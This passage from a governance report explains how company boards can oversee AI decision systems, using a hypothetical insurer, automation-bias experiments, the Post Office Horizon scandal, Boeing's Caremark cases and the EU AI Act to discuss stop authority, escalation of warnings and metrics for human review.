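Experiments on time pressure are less alarming than the Cigna case. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment that found automation bias in about 7% of assessments, also tested the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images in each round. *Stuck on Suggestions* counted a case as automation bias if someone's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, and their second was on the wrong side, as was the AI's.

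| With the AI's help | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its estimate) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error in all cases, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Time pressure did not make automation bias more common, but when the bias occurred under pressure, the mistakes were larger. The researchers conclude that pressure makes the bias more severe, but they had only 19 cases in each group, and the errors varied so much that the 8.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The evidence that reliance rose is stronger, because it comes from nearly all the assessments and the increase was statistically significant.

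The AI also helped people under time pressure. Hurried people with the AI did slightly better than unhurried people working alone, who were off by 13.6 points on average. With the countdown, people working alone were off by 15.3. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown differs from ordinary work, where the pressure usually comes from the number of cases.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found a similar pattern in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own answer. Seeing the system's answer raised their accuracy most when they had the least time, but they were still less accurate than the system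 alone.

When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every speed. They did not accept significantly more of its errors when they had to decide faster, though each person saw only two errors at each speed. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer came up, so people could not look at them again, whereas a reviewer at work usually can.

Hurried people rely more on the system, which is reasonable if it is more accurate than they are. But their review then removes few of the system's errors, and the company shouldn't count that review as a safeguard. The insurer could compare the share of planted errors that the handlers catch on quiet and busy days. If they catch 40% on quiet days and 25% on busy ones, the insurer has evidence for limiting how many claims one person may review in a day.

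### How long a fault runs before someone stops it

Boards fix their calendars early. In a survey covered by Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026), 62% of organisations scheduled regular board meetings at least two years ahead, and more than half set the agenda at least four weeks before a meeting. An AI system that develops a fault keeps making decisions in the meantime. The number of extra wrong decisions is

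harm = decisions per day × added error rate × days until someone stops the system

The added error rate covers only errors above the system's usual level. If a system makes 5,000 decisions a day and a fault adds 2 percentage points to its error rate, it makes 100 more wrong decisions a day than usual.

| When someone stops the system | Days | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice and act within a week | 6 | 600 |
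| At the next quarterly meeting, after an average wait | 45 | 4,500 |
| At the next quarterly meeting, after the longest wait | 90 | 9,000 |
| At the meeting after that, because staff found the fault three weeks before a meeting whose agenda had closed | 111 | 11,100 |

The long waits are avoidable, because management can normally act on any day and the chair can call an emergency meeting. They happen when someone writes the problem up for the next board meeting and nobody below the board believes they have the authority to switch the system off.

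The formula assumes that the fault stays the same size and that reviewers catch none of the extra errors. If they catch 40%, 5,400 of the 9,000 reach customers. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, although a refused claim for a burst pipe may matter much more than one for a bicycle.

Stopping a faulty system involves noticing the fault, deciding what to do and doing it, and each step takes time. If the error rate of the insurer's system rises from 5% to 8%, the system makes about 700 extra errors before the monthly audits detect the change. Waiting another 90 days for the board would add about 900. Giving someone the authority to act on the day of detection prevents those 900 errors, but only better monitoring can reduce the 700.

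### Who may stop a system, and at what threshold

A board can't decide to stop an AI system quickly enough, so it has to delegate that decision before anything goes wrong. It has to name the people who may stop the system and set the threshold at which they should do so.

The threshold shouldn't be as low as possible, because stopping a system also does harm. Without theirs, the insurer's four handlers can decide only 160 of the roughly 500 claims that arrive each working day. Looking only at money, it makes sense to stop when

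decisions per day × added error rate × cost of a wrong decision > cost of a day without the system

Suppose putting a wrong decision right costs $150 on average, and a day without the system costs $30,000 in overtime and delays. At 5,000 decisions a day, the break-even point is

30,000 / (5,000 × 150) = 4%

At an added error rate of 2%, a complete stop would cost twice as much as it saved. If a typical error cost $600, because it left people in damp houses, the break-even error rate would fall to 1%. Someone has to put a figure on harm to customers, and it is better for the board to debate it in advance than for a manager to guess it during an incident.

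A partial stop often creates much less work. For the builder whose invoices the system misreads, the insurer can keep the system running and send that builder's claims to a handler for a full assessment, which would be about ten claims a day, or two hours' work. The insurer's board might approve the following rules.

| Who may act | What they may stop | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any handler | The system's decision on one claim | Any doubt about it |
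| Claims desk manager | The system's use for one group of claims | Two wrong refusals in that group with the same cause |
| Chief risk officer, or a named deputy | The whole system | An added error rate above the limit the board has set |

None of these people should need permission to order a stop, and the company shouldn't punish anyone for a stop that proves unnecessary. The authority to stop the whole system should belong to someone who has no target for clearing claims. Restarting it should require the agreement of a second person who has seen evidence that the fault is gone, because a growing backlog will make people keen to switch it back on.

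The named deputy matters because the system also runs at weekends. If the 2% fault begins on a Friday evening and nobody can act before Monday morning, it causes about 250 wrong decisions. For a system that changes prices or trades shares every second, even an hour's delay is too long, so the company needs software that stops the system automatically at the threshold.

### Directors' own use of AI

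Directors also have too much to read. Law Debenture, a British provider of governance services, reports that the average board pack ran to 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019, while the number of meetings a year rose by 34%. Directors therefore receive about 70% more pages a year (1.27 × 1.34 = 1.70). Many now ask AI to summarise the papers, and some also ask it to test management's proposals. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director who has AI argue against every acquisition and a chief executive who has it play an activist investor.

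Three surveys from 2026 covered this. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) had 531 respondents, including some from non-profits. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports on a survey of 104 directors of US public companies. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) mainly surveyed company secretaries and in-house lawyers. OnBoard sells software to boards, as does Diligent, which published Nolen's article.

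| Survey | Use of AI for board work in the past six months | Rules for directors' use |
|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | 92% of directors | 63% of boards have no formal policy, and 6% enforce one |
| Nolen | 82% of directors, up from 66% in September 2025 | 54% of directors report no guidance, and 6% a formal policy for the board |
| Deloitte (public companies) | 71% of respondents didn't know whether their board used it for meeting-related work | 51% have no policy for the board, and 8% expect accuracy checks |

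Most directors say they use AI, but most of the people who run board meetings don't know whether directors use it, so at many companies probably nobody has tested the tools that directors rely on. About half of the directors in Nolen's survey had heard of board members using publicly available tools, which also puts confidential papers at risk. In OnBoard's survey, 54% of directors who used AI had it summarise documents, but in Nolen's only about 30% of all directors did.

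OnBoard stresses that 88% of boards with an enforced policy said they had become more effective over the past year, against 55% of boards with no policy. But only 32 respondents had such a policy, they rated their own boards, and OnBoard acknowledges that these boards are more often large and corporate. The policy may therefore explain little of the difference.

Jørgensen argues that AI is narrowing the information gap between directors and management by giving directors analytical tools that only executives used to have. AI could also make oversight more continuous by monitoring risks between meetings. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, but 99% of executives in PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026) said boards should use AI for oversight.

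The argument is strongest for directors who don't know what to ask. A director with no technical background could give an AI the insurer's board paper, with its 3% override rate, and ask what a sceptical claims expert would want to know. A good model might well suggest asking how many errors the handlers miss. Without that suggestion, the director might have accepted the 3% figure.

But AI can analyse only what it receives, and management still writes the board's papers. At Star Entertainment, an Australian casino company, executives failed to pass on serious warnings about money laundering. According to an account of the court case on Mondaq, the board papers mostly described a working compliance programme. An accurate summary of those papers would have been just as reassuring. In OnBoard's survey, 50% of respondents said AI had made preparing board materials more efficient, but only 7%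 said it had strengthened risk identification and oversight. So far, AI seems to have helped boards more with paperwork than with narrowing the gap.

**What a summary leaves out.** Suppose a board pack contains 20 facts that directors need, and an AI summary has a 95% chance of including each one. The chance that it includes all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

so nearly two summaries in three leave out something important. It makes matters worse if all the directors read the same one. Imagine a worrying figure on page 180 that each of ten directors has only a 20% chance of noticing. If they read the pack independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they all rely on one summary that omits the figure, the chance is zero. Using different AI tools would help somewhat, but their omissions can overlap.

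The company secretary can test a summary tool on last year's board packs. Someone lists 20 facts from the packs that later turned out to matter, including a few from the appendices, and counts how many appear in the tool's summaries. The directors then have a figure for their own tool instead of my invented 95%.

Directors also can't blame the length of the papers if they miss something. In the Star case, the directors argued that nobody could expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes before it began. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Justice Lee criticised this argument because a board can control what it receives. The judge thought AI could ease the overload if its use was "controlled and transparent". But according to *The unread board pack* (Maddocks, 2026), the judge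 also said that AI summaries don't replace careful reading, and that papers should be digestible without them.

**Testing a proposal on a chatbot**

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half talked to their peers.

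The people who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who had talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends and sounded authoritative, and that it lacked the caution people show when they might look foolish in front of colleagues.

The result on accuracy is weak because everyone was forecasting the same stock's price on the same day. Suppose the price had been $100 and the average forecasts were $110 in the ChatGPT group and $102 in the other group. The ChatGPT group would be closer if the price ended above $106, and the other group would be closer if it ended below. With one stock and one month, the experiment could compare the groups' accuracy only once. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the researchers chose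 Nvidia because its price had risen so much, and such a chart makes it especially tempting to expect further gains.

The rise in optimism and confidence doesn't depend on where the price ended up, so it is the more useful finding for boards. But the participants used a model well over a year old, and today's models may answer such questions differently. Boards also rarely have to forecast a share price one month ahead.

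A later experiment supports the worry about authoritative answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and participants' decisions did not improve overall.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with discussion. Boards already discuss proposals, but the discussion is less useful if every director arrives with the same chatbot's opinion. In Birchall's article, Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers warns that AI could become a new source of groupthink. Directors could write down their own view of a proposal before they consult AI, and tell the others when an argument came from it.

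### Signs a board can check

The software that records each approval can usually also show how long it took. The average time can hide rushed approvals. A handler who spends 30 seconds on each of 100 claims and about seven minutes on each of the other 60 has the same average as one who spends three minutes on all 160. The board should therefore ask what share of approvals took less time than an experienced person needs to open and read the file. Someone should audit those approvals first, although a high share doesn't prove bad reviewing, since some claims are very simple.

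Review times can also look normal while judgments change. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* followed auditors of mental health records before and after they began receiving AI recommendations. Their average review time fell only from 8.8 to 8.1 minutes per note, but pass rates on several items changed sharply. The study only compared results before and after, so the AI may not be the sole cause.

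Directors should see the backlog in days of work, next to the review times. A growing backlog means reviewers can't keep up. A backlog that disappears without extra staff or fewer cases may be worse, because reviewers may have started checking less.

A board can record how many pages its papers run to and how many working days before the meeting they arrive. At two minutes a page, a 220-page pack takes over seven hours to read. In a survey by Board Intelligence, 55% of respondents received their packs less than five working days before the meeting, and 20% rarely or never received them on time. If papers on AI keep arriving late, the board can refuse to decide on them until it has read them.

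Finally, directors can ask what happened between meetings. A system that makes 5,000 decisions a day makes 450,000 in 90 days, far too many for a board to examine. But the board can get a one-page list of every new model version, new use, changed limit, stop and restart since the last meeting, with the name of the person who approved each. Management at the insurer might let the system pay claims under $500 without a handler one month, then raise the limit to $2,000 the next. Either change could be sensible, but together they might remove human review from most claims before the board next meets. Internal audit should compare the list with the vendor's record of updates. If an update appears only in the vendor's record, probably nobody at the insurer tested it.

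## How warnings reach the board and what the law requires

Staff several levels below the board notice most faults first. A claims handler, for example, may keep overturning the same kind of refusal. Before directors hear about it, the handler has to tell a manager, who has to tell an executive, and each of them decides what to pass on.

### From the claims desk to the boardroom

Suppose a handler at the insurer notices that the system is misreading the large builder's invoices.

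| Who writes | What they write | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Handler, to the claims desk manager | "The system keeps refusing valid claims for this builder's work. I overturned three this week." | Nothing yet |
| Claims desk manager, in a weekly report | "One builder's invoices cause some reading errors, which handlers are correcting." | The refusals |
| Head of claims, in a monthly report | "Minor data-quality issues, mitigated by human review." | The builder |
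| Chief technology officer, in a quarterly board paper | "The system is performing as expected, with an override rate of 3%." | The problem |

Nobody in this chain has lied. The handlers correct some of the errors, and the manager cannot know that they miss 60 of the 100 wrong refusals each month.

The warning can also take up to 127 days (7 + 30 + 90) to reach the board if it just misses each report. In that time, the insurer wrongly refuses about 250 more customers.

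It may not arrive at all. If each of the three people between the handler and the board has a 70% chance of passing it on, it gets through with a probability of

0.7³ ≈ 34%

A second route that works half the time, such as a confidential hotline, would raise this to 1 − 0.66 × 0.5 = 67% if the two routes failed for unrelated reasons. But staff who keep quiet because they fear for their jobs will probably avoid both.

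### The Post Office's Horizon system

Warnings stalled in one well-documented case involving ordinary accounting software rather than AI. The Post Office, a British state-owned company, has thousands of branches run by sub-postmasters, who are contractors rather than employees. Its Horizon computer system kept the branches' accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office pursued the sub-postmaster for it and often prosecuted. Incorrect data from Horizon led to the wrongful conviction of 700 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to the BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair denies hiding key Horizon report*.

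A public inquiry has heard evidence on how this happened, but its chair has yet to publish findings on the company's governance. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes of the inquiry's report would not be ready for some months. *Report 2 for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*, by Dawson and Steward (2024), two governance experts whom the inquiry instructed, is the fullest analysis of the board so far. They chose three episodes to study and did not set out to establish facts.

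The first dates from 2004, when the Post Office was suing Julie Wolstenholme, a sub-postmistress in Lancashire, over a £25,000 shortfall. An independent expert, Jason Coyne, found that Horizon was defective. IT staff put the case on their own risk register, under a title that mentioned damage to the company's reputation and future losses. The chief executive asked who was instructing the lawyers, but did not ask whether the risk was on the board's register. The finance director was on holiday in July, so staff asked the acting chief operating officer to approve a settlement. The parent company's top lawyer had already concluded that nobody could really challenge Coyne's report. Both the acting chief operating officer and the finance director sat on the board, and apparently neither raised the case there.

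By 2013, MPs and a group of sub-postmasters were alleging miscarriages of justice. The Post Office had hired outside investigators, Second Sight. Their interim report of 8 July described bugs in Horizon, poor support for sub-postmasters and problems with the company's investigations and prosecutions. When the board met eight days later, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, encouraged the directors to take comfort that the investigators had found no systemic faults in Horizon. According to the minutes, they spent much of the discussion criticising how management had handled the review.

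The company's top lawyer, Susan Crichton, was due to present the paper on Horizon and past prosecutions. She told the inquiry that she was "waiting outside to be called in" (BBC, 2024).

According to Vennells, the chair, Alice Perkins, had kept Crichton out, and Vennells, who was not a lawyer, presented the paper instead (BBC live coverage, 2024).

That same month, a barrister, Simon Clarke, gave the Post Office written advice that pointed to the risk of wrongful prosecutions. The advice went to the legal department, and the board never saw it. In November, the head of risk governance gave the audit and risk committee a list of the main risks to the business, with "allegations relating to the integrity of the Horizon system" at the top. The directors could therefore know that Horizon was ranked first without knowing that the company might have convicted innocent people.

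At that meeting, Crichton's successor recommended that the Post Office stop bringing its own prosecutions. Vennells appears to have backed away from the recommendation when the non-executive directors disagreed with it, and the decision was delayed until February 2014. A later review, the Swift report, had only four copies, and none went to the board. Tim Parker, by then the chair, told the inquiry that Post Office lawyers had advised against sharing it and that he regretted following their advice.

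Dawson and Steward write that executives might hold back bad news because they don't understand it, don't think it matters to the company's strategy, expect blame and extra work, or worry about their own liability. One of Second Sight's investigators wrote in 2013 that Post Office staff probably feared "it will be career death to concede any failings whatsoever".

But the directors had enough information in their own papers in July 2013 to ask harder questions. They treated Horizon as an operational matter for management, which Dawson and Steward call a governance failure. Executives and directors also kept asking whether the technology was robust, when they needed to know whether the prosecutions were safe. An insurer's board could make the same mistake by asking whether its claims system is accurate but never asking which customers the system has wrongly refused.

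Horizon shows that warnings can stall at every level of a company, including the boardroom. But it is a single case, which the experts studied because it ended so badly, so it can't show how often boards miss warnings.

### Other routes to the board

An escalation trigger helps because it takes the decision to report away from people who might prefer to wait. After two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing set up reports meant to notify its board or a board committee of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. The Delaware judge Morgan Zurn describes the arrangement in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a decision discussed below.

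The insurer could adopt a similar rule. Whenever someone stops the system for a group of claims, the chair of the audit committee would get the handler's original note within 24 hours. Managers could add comments but couldn't rewrite the note, which would avoid the gradual softening shown in the table.

Too many triggers would bury the board. If a company has 30 AI systems with six triggers each, and each trigger gives a false alarm once in three and a half years, the board will get

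30 × 6 / 3.5 ≈ 51

false alarms a year, or about one a week. Most triggers should therefore alert an executive, and only those for serious harm or the loss of a fallback should go straight to directors.

Internal auditors can also warn the board, provided the people they audit don't control their careers. The audit committee should choose the head of internal audit, set that person's pay, and meet them regularly without executives present. APRA found that many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI, so they may need to borrow specialists from outside the team that runs the system.

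The Post Office had several such conflicts. Its top lawyer was responsible for both the team that prosecuted sub-postmasters and managing the outside review that criticised those prosecutions. A law firm that had worked on some of the old cases then reviewed them. The company asked another lawyer to check the firm's process, but Dawson and Steward found that this didn't make matters clear to the board.

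Directors can also talk to the people who do the work. Twice a year, the insurer's audit committee could spend half an hour with a claims handler and an engineer, without their managers, and ask which problems they have reported that nobody has fixed. Executives may reasonably worry that directors will start running the claims desk, so directors should ask questions but leave instructions to management.

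**Confidential channels.** Some employees will report a problem only if their manager can't find out who did it, so the company needs a confidential channel. It should also be open to contractors, the vendor's staff and customers, since the people who knew most about Horizon's faults were not Post Office employees. To test whether the company has kept its promise not to punish anyone, someone outside the reporting line should check a year later whether the people who raised concerns still work there and how their pay has changed.

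The number of reports is hard to interpret. Boeing's board learned in December 2023 that its Speak Up channel had received fewer reports that year than the year before. The drop could mean fewer problems, or that fewer people trusted the channel. Internal audit can test a channel by submitting an invented concern and timing the response. Boeing did something similar in its factories, where staff deliberately left objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find them.

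**Outside reviews.** According to Dawson and Steward, boards that lack specialist knowledge normally commission experts who report directly to them. But the Post Office had plenty of advice from forensic accountants, IT auditors and lawyers, and had difficulty knowing what to do with the findings. A board that commissions a review should write the question itself, read the full report as well as management's summary, and set a date by which management must answer each finding. Lawyers may want to limit circulation in case of a lawsuit, but directors can keep the report from outsiders and still read it themselves.

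### A one-page report on one AI system

Most of what a board needs to know about the insurer's system fits on a page. The made-up example below covers one quarter. The last column, which wouldn't appear in the real report, shows what people might do if their bonus or reputation depended on the figure.

| Figure | This quarter | Tell the board at once if | What a target would encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
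| Wrong recommendations in random audits | 30 of 600, or 5% (likely range 3% to 7%) | 17 or more in any month's 200 | Auditors relabel errors as "matters of judgment" |
| Planted errors that handlers caught | 40 of 100 (likely range 31 to 50) | Below 50 | Testers plant easier errors |
| Sound recommendations that handlers overturned in the test | 2 of 100 | Above 5 | Handlers approve everything |
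| Unaided accuracy on hard claims | 58%, down from 70% a year ago | Down 10 points or more | Managers pick easier claims or coach handlers on the test |
| People who have passed an unaided test in the past year | 2, with 3 needed | Below 3 | Managers lower the pass mark |
| Approvals made faster than anyone could read the file | 30% | Above 25% | Handlers leave claims open on the screen while doing something else |
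| Backlog | Half a day | Above 3 days | Handlers check less |
| Longest wait between a handler's first warning and the chief risk officer hearing of it | 9 days | Above 2 days | Staff mention problems aloud and write them down later |

Five of the eight figures cross their limits and should go at the top of the page: the planted errors, both skill figures, the fast approvals and the slow warning. Below the table, management lists what has been changed or stopped since the last meeting and says what it doesn't know, such as how the system treats customers over 70. Internal audit adds its own comment, which management can't edit.

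The page should also show how many customers the errors affect. At this error rate and catch rate, handlers miss about 300 wrong recommendations a month.

Suppose the board sets a target of 70% for the catch rate, and testers reach it by planting more misspelt names and fewer subtle errors. The estimate falls to 150, although nothing has changed for customers. Measures tend to become less reliable once they are targets, which is known as Goodhart's law.

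The people whose work a figure measures shouldn't produce it, and their bonuses shouldn't depend on it. Reading the figures in pairs also helps. Handlers can raise their catch rate by rejecting more recommendations, but they will then also overturn more recommendations that were sound. If they clear a backlog by checking less, more of their approvals will be suspiciously fast.

A trigger can also distort figures, because it gives people a reason to stay just below it. If the system's error rate is 5%, the monthly audit of 200 claims will find 15 or 16 errors, just below a trigger of 17, about one month in 18. If the audits find 15 or 16 four months in a row, the committee should ask to see the claims that auditors decided not to count as errors.

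### Delaware's duty of oversight

Many of the largest American companies, including Boeing, are incorporated in Delaware, and that state's law governs what their directors owe them. The duty to oversee the company takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 court decision. Directors can breach it in two ways:

- They make no real attempt to set up a system that reports risks to the board.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, or ignore a "red flag" that it shows them.

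Either way, shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they weren't doing their job. Even extreme carelessness isn't enough. The difference matters because Delaware lets companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, who called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

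The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. Normally they must first ask the board to bring the case. To skip that step, they must give specific facts showing that too many directors cannot judge the matter impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Most cases end at this stage, before any witness testifies. According to a post by Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, a claim against Meta's leaders in July 2025 was perhaps the first against a public company director to reach trial.

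Boeing has faced two such cases, with opposite results.

| | 2021 decision | 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Two crashes killed 346 people | A panel called a door plug blew off in flight, and eight people had minor injuries |
| The board's oversight beforehand | No committee responsible for aircraft safety, and no regular safety reports | Safety discussed at every board meeting, and a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise |
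| Result | The court let the case proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million and governance reforms | The court dismissed the case |

The reforms from the first case largely decided the second. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that the shareholders could no longer argue that Boeing had no reporting system, so they argued that its directors had ignored what the system reported. They filled 95 pages with warnings from board papers.

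Zurn held on 13 August 2026 that none of these was a red flag. A red flag must reach the directors and show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. The need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty, and the warning must be closely related to what later went wrong. Zurn agreed with Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and called the reports "yellow flags" at most.

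Two of the warnings are directly relevant to the risks of AI. The board knew that Boeing had a new and inexperienced workforce after the pandemic. The door plug came off because workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and nobody put the bolts back. No one on the job that day had experience opening or closing door plugs. Zurn nevertheless treated workforce inexperience as a business risk, which directors have wide freedom to manage, rather than a sign of illegality.

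The other warning concerned workers who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Management told the board in 2023 that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Because management was investigating causes and retraining staff, Zurn held that the reports showed it was actively managing the risk and didn't require the board to step in.

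Lawyers disagree about how much the Boeing decision changes. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast it with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. In that case, the court accepted a former executive's complaint as a red flag and said that several smaller warnings could together amount to one. The bank's board responded but took a year and a half to end the practice while it looked for ways to replace the income. Yim and colleagues consider that deliberate delay a critical difference from Boeing. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues present the Boeing decision as a restatement of existing limits, though their firm represented Boeing.

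No Delaware court had ruled on a *Caremark* claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog had posted nothing about such a ruling on its oversight page by mid-October, though it may have missed one. The blog's news links from November mention a Delaware suit over Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, but that suit appears to concern the financing, not the oversight of AI systems.

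If a court applied the Boeing reasoning to the insurer, it would probably treat a fall in the handlers' unaided accuracy as a business risk, like Boeing's inexperienced workforce. Evidence that the system was refusing valid claims in breach of insurance or discrimination law would be much closer to a red flag, especially if the board saw it and let the refusals continue.

### What the EU AI Act asks of users

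The EU AI Act deals more directly with human review. It divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them at work. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. In insurance, the high-risk category includes systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so a system that sorts household claims would probably fall outside it. But a system the insurer used to screen job applicants would probably be high-risk.

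Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

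A reviewer who can't overturn a recommendation without a manager's approval may lack the authority that Article 26 requires, and one who has never done the task unaided may lack the competence. The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require seeded error tests, but without a test of this kind, a company would struggle to show that its oversight is effective.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed areas. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready.

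A board may find that some of its company's high-risk systems aren't covered from December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system already on the market by then is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could therefore keep using an older hiring tool without the legal duty to staff its oversight properly, even though its reviewers would be just as prone to automation bias.

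Since February 2025, the Act has also required all providers and deployers, not only those with high-risk systems, to address AI literacy, meaning staff's ability to understand and use AI sensibly. Originally, companies had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff were sufficiently AI literate. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, as opposed to a purely voluntary one.

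Cooley describes the change differently, as a shift towards support for companies from the European Commission and member states, with a lighter burden of proof on each company. But Cooley also writes that the substance of the obligation remains, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new Article 4 still places it on providers and deployers. A training course may satisfy this duty without making people better reviewers. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered the doctors' scores even though they had taken 20 hours of AI training.

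### Whether the law rewards looking for problems

A cynical reading of the Boeing decision is that directors are safe if they receive many reports and keep good minutes. Regular updates about the certification problem, which went on for years, helped the directors' defence. Vague reports may help too. Boeing's board had learned that the US aviation regulator had sent the company formal notices, but Zurn held that these weren't red flags, partly because the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors knew exactly what the notices were about. Zurn also set aside the shareholders' accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers, because nothing in the complaint suggested that the board knew of it.

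On this view, an insurer's directors might prefer not to order a seeded error test. If they never learn that handlers catch only 40% of errors, nobody can accuse them of ignoring it. A lawyer might advise them to keep such results out of the board's papers, much as the Post Office's lawyers advised against sharing the Swift report.

But the decision also makes it safer for directors to look for problems. Zurn refused to turn detailed reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If the court had accepted the shareholders' argument, any frank report could have been used as evidence against the directors, and their lawyers would have had good reason to ask for fewer of them. Directors who find a problem and honestly try to fix it are now well protected, even if they fail. The Regions Bank case suggests that they are at much greater risk if they find illegal conduct and let it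 continue because it is profitable.

Delaware law therefore gives boards a reason to have a reporting system and respond to what it shows, but little reason to choose good tests. An insurer's board that received and discussed only an override rate each quarter would probably satisfy *Caremark* without knowing how many wrong decisions reached customers. SR 26-2, the American guidance on bank models, wouldn't fill this gap because it sets no specific duty for boards. The AI Act comes closer because it requires capable reviewers with real authority, but most of its duties for high-risk systems won't apply for another year.

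The stronger reason for directors to look for faults is the harm an undetected one does to the company and its customers. Boeing's directors won their case, but after the door plug came off, regulators grounded 171 aircraft, alleged 97 breaches of the rules and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month.

Good records and real oversight can also support each other. Debevoise points out that Boeing's papers recorded each risk along with the diagnosis of the problem, who was responsible for it and what they were doing. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, also note that the court examined the board's conduct in detail. After a poor seeded error test, the insurer's minutes could record the catch rate, the likely cause, the person responsible for improving it and the date of the next test. Directors with that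 record will find it hard to accept the same explanation again if the next result is no better.
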